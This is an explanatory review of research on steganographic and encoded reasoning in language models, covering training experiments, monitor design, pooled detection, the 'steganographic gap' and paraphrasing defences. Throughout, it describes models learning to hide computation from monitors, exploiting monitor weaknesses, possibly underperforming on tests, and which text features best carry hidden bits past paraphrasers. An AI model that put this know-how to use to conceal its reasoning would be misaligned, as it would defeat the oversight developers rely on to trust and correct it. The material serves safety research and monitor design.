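Models quickly learn to hide a message they already have, and to reason in a simple code if the text doesn't have to look normal. Training them to hide their reasoning in normal-looking text, called steganographic reasoning, is much harder. It often fails, and when it works, it usually takes several times as long as training them to hide a message. The main exception is a task whose visible text is full of arbitrary choices, which is also the kind of text that can carry the most hidden information.

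### What has appeared under training pressure

If a developer penalises a model during training whenever its reasoning contains certain words, the model may stop doing what the words described, or it may keep doing it and only stop using the words.

Skaf, Ibanez-Lissen, McCarthy and colleagues (2025), in *Large language models can learn and generalize steganographic chain-of-thought under process supervision*, observed the second outcome. They trained a model with reinforcement learning and penalized particular strings in reasoning that it needed for its task. The model replaced the strings with other symbols and kept solving the task the same way. When the penalty covered a class of strings, the model also replaced members of the class that had not appeared in training.

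*Can LLMs learn Steganographic Reasoning via RL?* (2025) describes experiments that contributed to the paper, in which a 3-billion-parameter model learned to encode the parts of its reasoning that it relied on. This was hard to achieve, and most attempts ran into one of two problems. In some, the model rarely tried a useful code, and reinforcement learning can only strengthen behaviour that the model tries. In others, the model learned to exploit weaknesses in the monitor instead.

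Some writers would not call the result steganography. *artkpv's shortform* objects that the substitutes are perfectly legible. The letters "R" and "L" apparently meant right and left, and a monitor could ask the model what they stood for. Schulz and colleagues also point out that the reasoning wasn't hidden in innocent-looking text, and they call it encoded reasoning instead.

The 2024 work by Mathew and colleagues has been cited as evidence that steganographic messaging can emerge when reinforcement learning penalises what a monitor detects. In 2025, Baker and colleagues found that training a model against a monitor taught it to obscure the reasoning that the monitor penalised, but they didn't show that the model used the obscured text to compute anything.

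Messaging and encoded reasoning have therefore both appeared under conditions that resemble real training. If steganographic reasoning were just the two combined, we might expect it to appear next. Schulz and colleagues tested this by measuring how easily models learn each of the three.

### Comparing the three behaviours

The researchers switched off the model's chain of thought and looked for hidden reasoning in its answers. This setup separates the ability to reason steganographically from the ability to control the chain of thought, since a model might have the first without the second.

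In each test of steganographic reasoning, the model answered an ordinary question while keeping track of something else, such as whether a running total was odd or even. It had to record every intermediate value in its visible answer, usually through small variations in formatting. It then gave the final value on a separate line, which the monitor didn't see. In the messaging tests, the prompt supplied the values, so the model only had to record them. In the encoded reasoning tests, the model skipped the ordinary question and wrote only a line of code words.

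Encoding accuracy is the share of intermediate values that a reader who knows the code can correctly recover from the text. A model might compute the values silently and then write them down, so the researchers also compared its final answers with those it gave when it had to answer immediately.

The monitor, GPT-5-mini, rated each text from 1 to 10 for content that didn't seem to serve the visible task, and the researchers counted a score of 3 or less as covert. When they checked the monitor, 94–99% of unaltered answers from the datasets scored 3 or less, compared with no more than 4% of answers with most kinds of conspicuous insertion. The monitor didn't know the codes. Schulz and colleagues note that if it had, it could have read the formatting codes directly.

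### Learning from examples in the prompt

Eight leading models first received a description of a code and two worked examples, and several could then hide a given sequence of ten values accurately without raising suspicion. For example, when each value was one of five digits, Gemini 3.5 Flash recorded 87% of the values correctly, with an average suspicion score of 1.2.

When the models had to compute the values themselves, almost every combination of model and code was either accurate or covert, but not both. The first few values were usually right, and the rest were no better than chance. Schulz and colleagues think the models worked out the first few steps silently and then wrote down the results, which is only messaging.

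In the five-cup shell game, no model did better with steganographic reasoning than when it answered immediately, though GPT-5.5 did benefit from encoded reasoning. GPT-5.5 could hide messages when given only a description and could use encoded reasoning after a few examples, but it did not learn to reason steganographically with up to five examples.

Schulz and colleagues also re-examined the best earlier evidence for steganographic reasoning in a prompted model. Zolkowski and colleagues had reported that GPT-4.5 solved slightly more hidden tracking problems when it tried to encode its working (about 75.5%, compared with 72.1%). OpenAI had since retired GPT-4.5, so Schulz and colleagues used seven models of similar ability.

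Two of the seven showed the same kind of gain. But the instructions for encoding also explained the hidden task more fully than the ordinary instructions. Giving every model the fuller explanation removed the whole gain for one of the two codes and about half of it for the other. In a larger test, the remaining gains were 5.3 and 3.7 percentage points. These gains were real, but the text contained no usable record of the working, since decoding it recovered the hidden values no better than chance. Schulz and colleagues suspect that trying to encode each step led the models to work through the problem step by step, though they didn't test this.

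### Reinforcement learning

They next trained Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, an open model with 35 billion parameters. The hidden task was to record whether a total was odd or even after each of five steps. The reward depended on the share of values the model recorded correctly, with a deduction for suspicion.

The model learned encoded reasoning almost immediately and messaging within about a hundred training steps, both with near-perfect accuracy. Its accuracy on steganographic reasoning was still only 69% at step 760, against 50% for guessing. It always got the first value right but was close to guessing from the third onwards. Getting two values right and guessing the other three would average 70%, so the score isn't evidence that the model had learned even part of the method.

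Limited capacity can't explain this failure, because the hidden working was only five bits long and the same model had learned to hide five given bits with the same code in answers to the same kind of question. The monitor's penalty doesn't explain it either, because the messaging run faced the same penalty.

The formatting codes might have been a bad fit for the model, so Schulz and colleagues also let the model invent its own codes. Over ten values, it reached 98% accuracy in encoded reasoning within 100 training steps and 99% in messaging within 140. Its accuracy in steganographic reasoning rose to between 54% and 59% by step 100 and was still in that range at step 280.

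### Supervised fine-tuning

Supervised fine-tuning trains a model to reproduce worked examples, so the model doesn't have to discover a behaviour by chance first. Schulz and colleagues fine-tuned six models on answers that already contained the correct hidden values, inserted by a program. The two hidden tasks were a running total modulo 3 (the remainder after dividing by 3) and the five-cup game.

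The table gives the number of training steps each model needed to reach 95% encoding accuracy.

| Model | Running total: messaging | Running total: steganographic reasoning | Five cups: messaging | Five cups: steganographic reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 500 | 10,200 | 700 | Not by 1,400 |
| Nemotron-3-Super | 700 | 6,800 | 500 | 2,300 |
| gpt-oss-120B | 1,000 | Not by 10,000 | 800 | 1,900 |
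| Inkling-Small | 1,100 | 3,000 | 300 | 900 |
| Lightning-30B | 2,100 | Not by 21,000 | 1,900 | Not by 19,000 |
| Inkling | 1,000 | Not by 2,000 | Not tested | Not tested |

Steganographic reasoning succeeded in six of the eleven combinations and took between 2.4 and 20 times as many steps as messaging. Encoded reasoning took no more than 200 steps in any of them.

The five failed runs might have succeeded with more training. Qwen on the five-cup game and Inkling on the running total had only twice as many steps as they had needed for messaging, and all six successful runs took longer than that. Inkling is by far the largest model in the table, with 975 billion parameters, but such a short run doesn't show much about whether size helps. The other three failed runs had about ten times as many steps as messaging had needed. Qwen would also have failed on the running total if its training had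 stopped there, but it succeeded at twenty times.

Qwen's progress on that task was also very uneven. Until step 4,300, it never got all nine values right in any test answer. The share of answers with all nine right then stayed below 10% until about step 9,500, and rose above 90% within roughly 900 more steps. A developer who tested only for complete hidden calculations would have seen almost no sign of the ability for most of the training.

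How quickly models learn encoded reasoning depends on the code. Guo and colleagues (2026) found in *All Code, No Thought* that reasoning in ciphers improves only slowly with more fine-tuning data, and that models do better with ciphers that are common in their pretraining data. In the experiments by Schulz and colleagues, a model needed only one code word for each possible value, while a cipher disguises all of the reasoning text.

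### A task full of arbitrary choices

The results changed completely when the visible task was a knapsack problem. The model gets a list of items, each with a weight and a value, and has to find the most valuable selection within a weight limit. It was instructed to try a series of random selections and report the best one. The problem doesn't determine which selections to try, so the model can record one bit by including or leaving out a given item.

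GPT-5.5 managed this without any training, using a description of the code and eight worked examples. It tracked an odd-or-even state over 24 steps and recorded all 24 states correctly. Its final answers were right 92% of the time, compared with 46% when it answered immediately, which is no better than guessing. The other eight models in the test lost track partway, most within the first few steps.

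With reinforcement learning, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B went from chance to 100% encoding accuracy in about twenty training steps on a knapsack task with nine hidden values. It had failed with five values when the visible text was an answer to an algebra question. The penalty for suspicion was milder in the knapsack runs, removing at most 50% of the accuracy reward instead of 90%. This difference probably mattered little, because the model's text became less suspicious during training.

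In that experiment the researchers rewarded each hidden value separately, which no real developer would do. They therefore repeated it, rewarding only a correct final answer and keeping the deduction for suspicion. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B didn't learn the task in 40 steps. Qwen3.5-397B-A17B, which is about eleven times as large, answered perfectly by step 30. The accuracy of its hidden working rose to 100% over the same period, because it had started using the code to help it reach the answer.

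This result is the closest to what might happen by accident, but two features make it less realistic. The prompt still described the code, so the model didn't have to invent one. The model's text was also fairly conspicuous, with an average suspicion score of 5.2, well above the threshold of 3 for covert text, though the score was still falling when training stopped.

### Testing whether the model uses the hidden values

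A model could write a correct series of hidden values without using them. Schulz and colleagues tested this by changing one value in a model's own text and letting the model continue. For example, if a running total modulo 3 is 1 and the researchers change it to 2 in the text, a model that reads its text will be off by one from then on, while a model that computes silently from the prompt will return to the correct total.

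They did this 20 times at each of nine positions, for eight models that had learned the behaviour through training. In the two knapsack runs with reinforcement learning, 84% and 71% of the later values followed the error, wherever it occurred. The fine-tuned Qwen model followed an error only 2.5% of the time when it was at the first position, but 80–95% of the time when it was at the fifth or later.

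These models could therefore track about three or four steps silently and had to read the text after that. In the earlier formula, which gives s × b / k hidden bits for s steps of b bits each, k was about 3 or 4. Untrained models had also started guessing after the first few values, so two different measurements gave roughly the same limit. GPT-5.5 seems able to track more steps. Answering immediately, it got 45 of 50 ten-step odd-or-even problems right, but it could only guess on 24-step problems.

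The models differed in how much they relied on their text. After an error in the running total, 43% of the later values that Nemotron-3-Super wrote matched the correct total and 28% followed the error. Inkling-Small had the same training but relied mostly on its text, with 53% of later values following the error and 24% matching the correct total. Errors in the first four positions weigh heavily in these averages because more values come after them.

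Circuit theory suggests that a model of fixed depth should have to write down the ball's position if the five-cup game runs long enough, but ten steps may be too few to force it. Errors also put a model in a situation it never encountered in training. Schulz and colleagues say there is good but not conclusive evidence that the successful models reasoned through their text.

### Too many jobs in one pass

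Steganographic reasoning seems to require only skills that the models easily learned separately. Schulz and colleagues suggest that the difficulty is using them all at once, in a single pass through the network.

In steganographic reasoning, the model has to decode, compute, encode and continue the visible answer before it produces the next token. Messaging requires no decoding or computing, and encoded reasoning requires no visible answer.

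The knapsack results fit this explanation. Choosing whether to include an item in a random selection requires no reasoning, so the model can use the forward pass for the hidden calculation. Steganographic reasoning then becomes, in effect, encoded reasoning. Fine-tuning might gradually teach a model to handle the harder case, in which the visible task also requires reasoning, while reinforcement learning never does.

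The experiments weren't designed to test this hypothesis. If it is right, the obstacle may shrink as models learn to do more in each pass. Schulz and colleagues note that in each setting where only some models succeeded, the more capable one learned steganographic reasoning. Doing more in each pass would also make hidden reasoning easier in a second way, because the model would have to record fewer intermediate values.

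### Free choices add both room and ease

The hidden payloads in these experiments were very small, at 5 bits in the failed reinforcement learning run and about 14 bits in the fine-tuning runs with a running total. With a root rate of 1, the square-root law would allow 14 bits in about 200 tokens. The models failed at payloads well below what either growth law would allow, because they couldn't compute in the channel.

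The knapsack task made the computation easier and also provided more secure capacity than the formatting codes. Ordinary text rarely contains doubled spaces or bold type on random words, so a simple program could detect many of the formatting codes from a few examples, even when GPT-5-mini flagged nothing unusual.

A random selection from five items, by contrast, involves five yes-or-no choices. If each is a fair coin toss, 24 selections contain 120 bits of entropy, and GPT-5.5 used only 24 of those bits. When the inputs to an odd-or-even count are random, the successive states of the count also look like coin tosses. If an innocent writer chose at random, the hidden states would therefore not change the statistics of the selections, and the payload could grow in proportion to the number of selections.

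Real models may not choose so evenly. Suppose an innocent model includes the first item 70% of the time instead of 50%. Replacing those choices with coin tosses adds about 0.12 bits of divergence per selection, or 2.8 bits over 24 selections. That is close to the 3 bits in the earlier wording example, so the square-root law would start to restrict the payload around this length.

*StegoBench* (2026) also suggests that convenient choices make a code easier to learn. It tests which of 18 published methods for hiding messages in text a model can learn through fine-tuning. Fine-tuning succeeded when encoding required only choices about individual tokens, and the evidence was strongest for methods based on word choice. These tests cover only hidden messages, so they don't show that a model could also use the same choices to compute.

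Schulz and colleagues warn that real agents' transcripts are full of arbitrary choices, such as variable names in a program, and say that monitors should pay particular attention to these choices. Mathematical reasoning gives a model fewer of them because about half the tokens are nearly forced. Transcripts of the same length can therefore differ in how many bits a model could hide in them and in how easily it could use those bits to reason.

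### The largest models remain untested

Schulz and colleagues used reinforcement learning on small and mid-sized models and fine-tuned mostly small ones. They gave the leading models only instructions and examples, the weakest of the three methods. They say that larger training runs were beyond their budget, and they would like safety teams at the leading companies to try them.

In other respects the experiments made learning easier than it would be in practice. Most training runs rewarded or demonstrated each hidden value, and all the hidden tasks were far simpler than planning an escape from a company's servers. Some inconspicuous code might still work in any text and be as easy to learn as the one in the knapsack task. Schulz and colleagues think this is unlikely, because reinforcement learning should have favoured such a code when the model designed its own.

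They give three possible reasons why nobody has seen steganographic reasoning in a production model: current training does little to reward it, models lack control over their chains of thought, or the skill is hard to learn. The second reason may not last, because Pachocki and colleagues found that training can increase that control.

A developer would therefore like to know whether a model already has the skill, even if it never shows it. On 4 December 2026, Shiromani and colleagues, in *Detecting Steganographic Reasoning Capability via Transfer Learning Effects*, described an attempt to detect it through transfer, the effect that learning one task has on learning another. In principle, a model that can already reason steganographically might learn a new hidden-reasoning task unusually quickly. But any test based on learning speed would need a careful baseline, because the extra training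 that steganographic reasoning required varied from 2.4 to 20 times even among models that presumably started without the skill.

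## How do monitoring, pooling and paraphrasing change the limit?

The square-root law applies to the best possible statistical test, but most monitors in use are language models that read for suspicious content, and they can miss payloads that the best test would detect. Testing many transcripts together makes the limit much stricter, because the relevant length becomes the total text a model writes with one hiding scheme. Such tests need a reliable description of normal text, which may not exist for a model's reasoning. A developer can avoid needing one by measuring who benefits from reading a transcript. Paraphrasing the text can destroy much of a payload without detecting it.

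### Reading and counting

Under Filler's theorem, no monitor that sees only the text can detect a payload that grows more slowly than √n, even if the monitor reads for meaning. A payload that grows faster will be caught, but only if someone runs a suitable test.

In the earlier wording example, the payload reduced the number of "can"s from 6,000 to 5,900. Every sentence was still normal English, so a language model looking for suspicious text would find none. Similarly, the monitor in Karpov's experiments missed almost all the single-digit messages from Claude Opus 4.5, although a simple letter count could have caught them.

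Readers notice individual odd phrases, so the limit they impose depends differently on the text's length. Suppose each hidden bit has a 1 in 1,000 chance of producing a phrase odd enough to be flagged, and innocent text never contains such phrases. A payload of 100 bits then goes undetected 90% of the time, and one of 5,000 bits less than 1% of the time. These odds are the same however long the surrounding text is, so the safe payload doesn't grow with length. If innocent text also contains odd phrases, the monitor has to tolerate more of them in longer texts, and the safe payload again grows with the square root of length. If the hider never writes anything odd, the payload can grow in proportion to length without the reader noticing.

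Anwar, Bakker and colleagues compare real reading monitors with an ideal one. The monitor has to predict something about a model's output from its reasoning, such as whether its code will cheat on a test. An ideal monitor knows exactly how the model gets from its reasoning to its output. A real monitor may misinterpret the reasoning, which they call the information gap (G). It may also misjudge the output even when it predicts the output correctly, which they call elicitation error (E). They prove that the real monitor's accuracy is at most

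√(2(G + E))

below the ideal monitor's, where both errors are KL divergences in nats. If the errors add up to 0.02, the shortfall is at most 20 percentage points. If they add up to 0.5, the limit is 100 points and guarantees nothing.

Anwar, Bakker and colleagues expect elicitation error to dominate for current models, because these models have little ability to hide their reasoning. A monitor makes this kind of error when, for example, a plausible excuse in the text misleads it. If a model reasons steganographically, the information gap could dominate instead, and reading more carefully might not help a monitor that doesn't know the code.

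A copy of the monitored model has no information gap, because it interprets the reasoning exactly as the original does. The developer only needs to judge what the copy produces when it continues from the transcript, and doesn't have to trust what the copy says about the transcript.

### Adding up the evidence

One transcript often contains too little evidence for any test. If a payload shifts a test score by half a standard deviation, a monitor that wrongly flags 1% of transcripts without payloads will catch only about 3% of those with them.

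If the monitor adds up the scores of 1,000 such transcripts, the total shifts by 500 standard deviations of a single score. The total's own standard deviation is only √1,000 ≈ 32 times that of a single score. The total therefore shifts by about 16 of its own standard deviations, and the monitor will practically never confuse these transcripts with innocent ones.

Pooling also allows the very low false alarm rates that a developer needs. A monitor that wrongly flags 1% of a million innocent transcripts produces 10,000 false alarms. Ker (2007) argues that rates around 1 in 100,000 cannot be achieved with a single cover, unless the hiding method leaves a distinctive signature or the cover is enormous. With a shift of half a standard deviation per transcript, a pooled test at that false alarm rate catches half of all payloads when it pools 73 transcripts and 99% when it pools 174.

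The next table applies the square-root law to transcripts of 10,000 tokens each, with a root rate of 1.

| Transcripts tested together | Total tokens | Safe payload in total | Safe payload per transcript |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,000 | 100 bits | 100 bits |
| 100 | 1 million | 1,000 bits | 10 bits |
| 10,000 | 100 million | 10,000 bits | 1 bit |
| 1,000,000 | 10 billion | 100,000 bits | 0.1 bits |

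In the five-cup shell game, 100 bits are enough to record 43 positions, 10 bits are enough for four, and 1 bit isn't enough for even one. A model that used the same imperfect scheme in all its work could therefore hide very little in each transcript.

Pooling transcripts also makes the square-root law apply to nearly perfect schemes. In the earlier calculation, a model that misjudged its own word probabilities by 0.2 percentage points could write about 1.25 million tokens before the law restricted it. A single transcript would probably never be that long, but 125 transcripts of 10,000 tokens reach that total. The law would still not restrict a perfectly secure scheme, because it causes no shift in any transcript and pooling therefore has nothing to add up.

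### What pooling requires

According to *Transformers for Pooled Steganalysis* (2025), the usual method is to run a detector on each object separately and combine the results with a pooling function. Earlier research summarised in *Pooled steganalysis in JPEG* (Zakaria, Chaumont and Subsol, 2019) found that averaging the scores is best if the monitor doesn't know how the hider spreads the payload, and that knowing the spreading strategy improves detection.

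How the monitor pools scores can matter a lot if a model hides its reasoning only occasionally. Suppose 100 transcripts out of 10,000 contain a payload, and each payload shifts the score by one standard deviation. The total score for all 10,000 then shifts by only one standard deviation of that total. If the monitor could pool just the 100 transcripts with payloads, their total would shift by 10 of its standard deviations. In Dworetzky and Fridrich's model, the best pooled test multiplies each score by the shift expected from any payload in that transcript, so transcripts without payloads don't dilute the evidence. A developer can't know these shifts, but could separately pool transcripts from tasks where hidden reasoning would be most useful, such as long tasks with access to sensitive systems.

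Adding up the scores also works only if the payloads shift them in the same direction. If half the shifts are positive and half negative, they cancel. The monitor can instead check whether the scores are more spread out than usual. For the 1,000 transcripts with shifts of half a standard deviation, this test gives a gap of about 5.6 standard deviations instead of 16. If the hider could keep the directions unpredictable, the total safe payload would grow as N^(3/4), where N is the number of transcripts, because the evidence depends on the square of each shift.

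Real detectors may also gain less from pooling than the table suggests. In the image experiments where the safe payload grew as n^0.85, going from one image to 10,000 would cut the safe payload per image to about a quarter, rather than to a hundredth. Nobody has measured the corresponding exponent for transcripts.

The main drawback of pooling, as Pevný and Nikolaev (2015) point out, is that the verdict applies to the whole set. A developer may learn that a model is hiding something in 1,000 transcripts without learning which ones to examine. Pooling works best against a model that hides things regularly, and the verdict may come too late if the model needed only a few transcripts to do serious harm.

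Errors in the monitor's model of normal text add up across transcripts in the same way as payloads. Suppose a harmless change to the model's instructions shifts every transcript's score by 0.05 standard deviations. Over 1,000 transcripts, the total score is off by about 1.6 of its own standard deviations. Over 100,000 it is off by about 16, which makes a false alarm almost certain.

### Measuring who benefits from a transcript

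The steganographic gap, introduced earlier, needs no baseline of normal text, because it compares how much a transcript helps the monitored model and a trusted model. Anwar, Piskorz and colleagues give both models the same question, with and without the transcript, and require them to answer immediately. The usable information I(M) is the accuracy that model M gains from the transcript, and the gap is

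Δ = I(monitored model) − I(trusted model).

Dividing this by I(monitored model) gives the normalised gap, which is the share of the useful information that the trusted model can't use. (The general definition allows other measures of success besides accuracy, and it uses the best performance each kind of model can achieve.)

Suppose a transcript secretly encodes the ball's position in the five-cup shell game. Without the transcript, both models guess correctly 20% of the time. With it, the monitored model is right 90% of the time and the trusted model 34%. The usable information is therefore 70 percentage points for the monitored model and 14 for the trusted model, so the gap is 56 points and the normalised gap is 0.8 (56/70). If the transcript stated the position openly, both models would reach 90% and the gap would be zero.

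The classical detection problem is a special case in which the question is whether a text contains a payload, and the monitored model always answers correctly. The normalised gap is then 1 minus the total variation distance between innocent texts and texts with payloads. This distance is 1 if a test can always separate the two kinds of text. It is 0 if they have the same distribution, as in a perfectly secure scheme, which therefore has a normalised gap of 1. A payload that shifts a count by 2 standard deviations gives a distance of about 0.68 and a normalised gap of about 0.32.

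The square-root law limits the amount of hidden content, but the steganographic gap depends on how useful that content is. A single hidden bit can produce a large gap if it decides the answer to an important question. A watermark that identifies the company behind a model produces no gap on unrelated tasks, because knowing the company doesn't help with them.

Measuring the gap still takes many runs. If each of the four accuracies comes from an independent set of runs on T tasks, the standard error of the gap is at most 1/√T. A 20-point gap is then at least two standard errors from zero with 100 tasks per set, but a 1-point gap may require 40,000 per set.

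### Testing the steganographic gap

Anwar and colleagues first simulated hidden reasoning by taking ordinary reasoning and encrypting some of its words with a cipher. The trusted model saw the encrypted version, and the monitored model saw the original. When the two models had the same ability, the normalised gap rose smoothly from 0 when no words were encrypted to 1 when all were. With a weaker trusted model and little encryption, the gap was negative, because the weaker model benefited more from reading the solution.

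They then trained models to use code words while tracking whether a coin showed heads or tails. One model had one code word for each side, another had two for each side, and a third used no code. When the model with the larger code wrote the reasoning, the normalised gap was 0.92 if the trusted reader was the model with no code and 0.29 if it was the model with the smaller code. The gap was about zero whenever a model was its own trusted reader.

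The gap also shrank when the trusted model had a larger token budget for thinking, which let it work out the meaning of the code words more often. A gap therefore shows that a particular reader can't use some of the information, but a better reader may be able to recover it.

In another experiment, researchers fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on 2,000 to 6,000 examples of reasoning in a cipher. The model's task was to write a program with a secret backdoor, and the test question was which input would trigger it. The gap grew with more training. Trusted models based on GPT-4.1 showed smaller gaps than those based on GPT-5, perhaps because related models can read similar codes more easily or because the newer models have stricter safeguards.

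A model can also encode information in a way that anyone can use. Anwar and colleagues trained a model to write summaries of loan applications and then make decisions from them. The training data favoured one nationality, but the model had to avoid mentioning nationality, so it learned to use a positive or negative tone instead. The original model, without this training, could make equally accurate decisions from the summaries, so there was no positive gap. A low gap therefore shows that the trusted model can use the same information, but the writing may still be dishonest.

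### What the steganographic gap can miss

The gap depends on the test question. When the cipher disguised words but not numbers, the gap was near zero for solving mathematics problems. The gap for detecting remarks about being evaluated rose sharply as more words were in cipher. A developer who tested only the mathematics would have missed the hidden remarks.

Testing more questions helps, but Anwar and colleagues prove that for any finite list of test questions, a payload can exist that affects none of them but does affect another question. They also prove that a payload can appear useless if the test omits relevant context. Suppose a hidden bit means "yes" on some days and "no" on others. If the test doesn't give the model the date, the bit is no help and the gap is zero. In real use, where the date is available, the model can work out from the same bit exactly what to do.

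The model might also deliberately perform badly on the test. Anwar and colleagues argue that this would be hard to do convincingly, because the model would have to match the trusted model's performance without knowing which trusted model the developer was using. But they accept that the risk remains.

A gap can also appear for innocent reasons. In one test, the trusted model was only 48% accurate with encoded loan summaries, although an honest reading of the finances allowed roughly 70%. Most of the shortfall came from the summaries' unfamiliar writing style. When the trusted model first rewrote each summary in its own style, its accuracy rose to 65%.

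The main practical difficulty may be finding a suitable trusted model. It has to be about as capable as the monitored model, and the developer has to be confident that it hasn't learned the code. For a company's most capable model, the closest match may be an earlier version from the same family, which could have learned the same code. The method also requires questions with known answers and a safe place to replay the transcript. It can't detect a payload whose effects come after the test.

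### Paraphrasing as noise

A developer can also rewrite the text before the model reads it again, acting as the active warden in the prisoners' problem. Hopper, Langford and von Ahn describe postal censors who randomly deleted innocent-looking sentences to block secret messages. They also prove that, under their assumptions, a hiding scheme can survive some interference.

*Preventing Language Models From Hiding Their Reasoning* (Roger and Greenblatt, 2023) measured how much hidden information survives paraphrasing. Programs using language models hid random bits in answers to questions, GPT-3.5-Turbo paraphrased the answers, and a decoder tried to recover the bits. Roger and Greenblatt wrote the hiding programs themselves because they expected such programs to hide messages better than the models of the time could.

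Paraphrasing almost always reduced the payload to less than 2 bits per answer, or at most 3 bits per kilobyte. The answers typically contained hundreds of bits of entropy, so very little of the possible payload survived. In a separate experiment, training GPT-3.5-Turbo to record an intermediate result by choosing one of 18 opening sentences raised its success rate on the hidden task from 54% to 80%. A choice among 18 sentences carries up to 4.2 bits, more than usually survived paraphrasing.

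At about 4 bytes per token, 3 bits per kilobyte is about 120 bits in 10,000 tokens, compared with 5,000 bits under perfect security with the earlier round numbers. Paraphrasing alone lowers the limit, but the limit still grows in proportion to length rather than to its square root, so a million tokens could carry 12,000 bits.

Combining paraphrasing with a statistical test is more restrictive. Suppose a reader gets 40% of the hidden bits wrong after paraphrasing, compared with 50% for guessing. Each hidden bit then conveys at most 0.03 bits of the message, so the hider needs about 34 times as many hidden bits to send the same message reliably. If a monitor tests the text before it is paraphrased, the extra bits all count towards detection. With a root rate of 1, the safe payload in 10,000 tokens falls from 100 bits to about 3. Noise can also remove the extra logarithmic factor that coding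 adds.

### The costs and limits of paraphrasing

At 2023 prices, having GPT-3.5-Turbo paraphrase GPT-4 added about 5% to the cost, but Roger and Greenblatt estimated that it would make users wait 50% longer. Paraphrasing barely affected the quality of mathematics answers. On more open-ended questions, it lowered by 8% the rate at which a judge preferred the answers to reference answers.

The paraphraser has to be too weak to decode the hidden message, or it might preserve the message. But a weak paraphraser may not be capable enough to change the text safely. In a program, for example, the order of two steps might be arbitrary or essential, and the paraphraser has to be able to tell which. Roger and Greenblatt warn that this problem will grow if the most capable models become much more capable than the best model developers can trust.

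A monitor that reads the answers can cover some of the paraphraser's weaknesses. For example, a paraphraser may leave an invented acronym alone because it can't tell whether the acronym is real. Having GPT-3.5-Turbo score the answers for suspiciousness ruled out the most obvious use of such acronyms, but a more cautious use still carried about 2 bits.

Anwar and colleagues tested paraphrasing on six codes they had taught a model to use in loan summaries. Two codes used formatting, two used wording, and two used the meaning of the summary. The table shows how often a decoder made the right decision after mild or aggressive paraphrasing. Before paraphrasing, the decoder was right 100% of the time for every code, while guessing would have been right 50% of the time.

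| What carried the information | After mild paraphrasing | After aggressive paraphrasing |
|---|---|---|
| Formatting | 100% and 96% | 61% and 74% |
| Wording | 84% and 50% | 38% and 52% |
| Meaning | 100% and 100% | 95% and 100% |

Aggressive paraphrasing damaged the honest content in 16% of the summaries checked, compared with 3% for mild paraphrasing. In one case it changed annual expenses of $18,742 into monthly expenses of the same amount. It also had almost no effect on the codes based on meaning. Zhou and May (2026), in *Conceptual Steganography*, likewise found that content-preserving paraphrase is an incomplete defence, and that a paraphraser given the hiding strategy closes much, but not all, of the gap.

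A paraphraser can also translate a code instead of scrambling it. Anwar and colleagues trained a small model to rewrite the coin-tracking text so that the steganographic gap shrank but the original model's answers stayed the same. The trusted model could then use nearly all the information. However, the task was very simple, and the developer already had a trusted model to use in training.

### A square-root law for rewriting monitors

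Li and Craver's square-root law limits how many errors a monitor needs to introduce to destroy a message when the sender and reader have no secret key. The law holds even for a message of fixed length.

Suppose the message is a single yes or no, and the reader finds it by checking which of two equally common phrases appears more often in 10,000 choices. If the text is to look innocent, the winning phrase will usually appear fewer than 5,100 times. A monitor that knows the rule can reverse the message about 95% of the time by replacing 100 instances of the winning phrase with the other. With a million choices, it has to replace about 1,000, which is 0.1% of the choices instead of 1%. A larger majority would be harder for the monitor to reverse but easier to detect.

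The law doesn't apply if the sender and reader already share a key, as two copies of a model might through their weights. It matters more for copies that try to agree on a new secret through monitored text. Li and Craver conclude that an active warden can delay such an agreement indefinitely by changing a vanishingly small proportion of the text.

### Training on paraphrased reasoning

Paraphrasing can also help a developer check whether a model already relies on hidden reasoning. In *Do reasoning models use their scratchpad like we do?*, Roger (2025) took 10,000 correct chains of thought on math problems from an early version of Claude 3.7 Sonnet and had Claude 3.5 Sonnet paraphrase them. Roger then trained one copy of the base model on the originals and another on the paraphrases. If the exact wording had carried an important part of the reasoning, the copy trained on paraphrases should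 have done worse.

The two copies were almost equally accurate on MATH, a standard set of math problems. Copies that learned to answer without reasoning, or after counting to 3,000, did poorly, so the reasoning mattered. In the discussion below the post, Roger assumed that paraphrasing had broken at least a fifth of any link between wording and reasoning. On that assumption, encoded reasoning could account for at most about 7 percentage points of accuracy, while the whole chain of thought added more than 50.

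Anwar and colleagues object that either outcome has more than one explanation. If the copies perform equally well, there may have been no code, or both copies may have learned a code that survived paraphrasing. If the copy trained on paraphrases does worse, the paraphraser may have removed a code or damaged the honest reasoning. Their loan experiments show that codes can survive paraphrasing and that paraphrasing can damage content. But Anwar and colleagues taught the model those codes deliberately, and codes that emerge in ordinary training might be easier to disrupt.

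Anthropic has also used this test on Claude Opus 4.6, a later model. The original result is still evidence against large amounts of wording-based encoding in an early-2025 model's mathematical reasoning. It provides little evidence about rare hidden reasoning on other tasks, or about current models with more control over their chains of thought.

A more direct test would be to paraphrase each part of the chain of thought before the model continues, which is also the live defence Roger and Greenblatt had in mind for long reasoning. But in a preliminary experiment, Roger found that asking the model to divide its thoughts into marked blocks lowered its accuracy on MATH by 7%, even without paraphrasing. Training the model to reason in blocks first might reduce this loss, and Roger proposed this as a further experiment.
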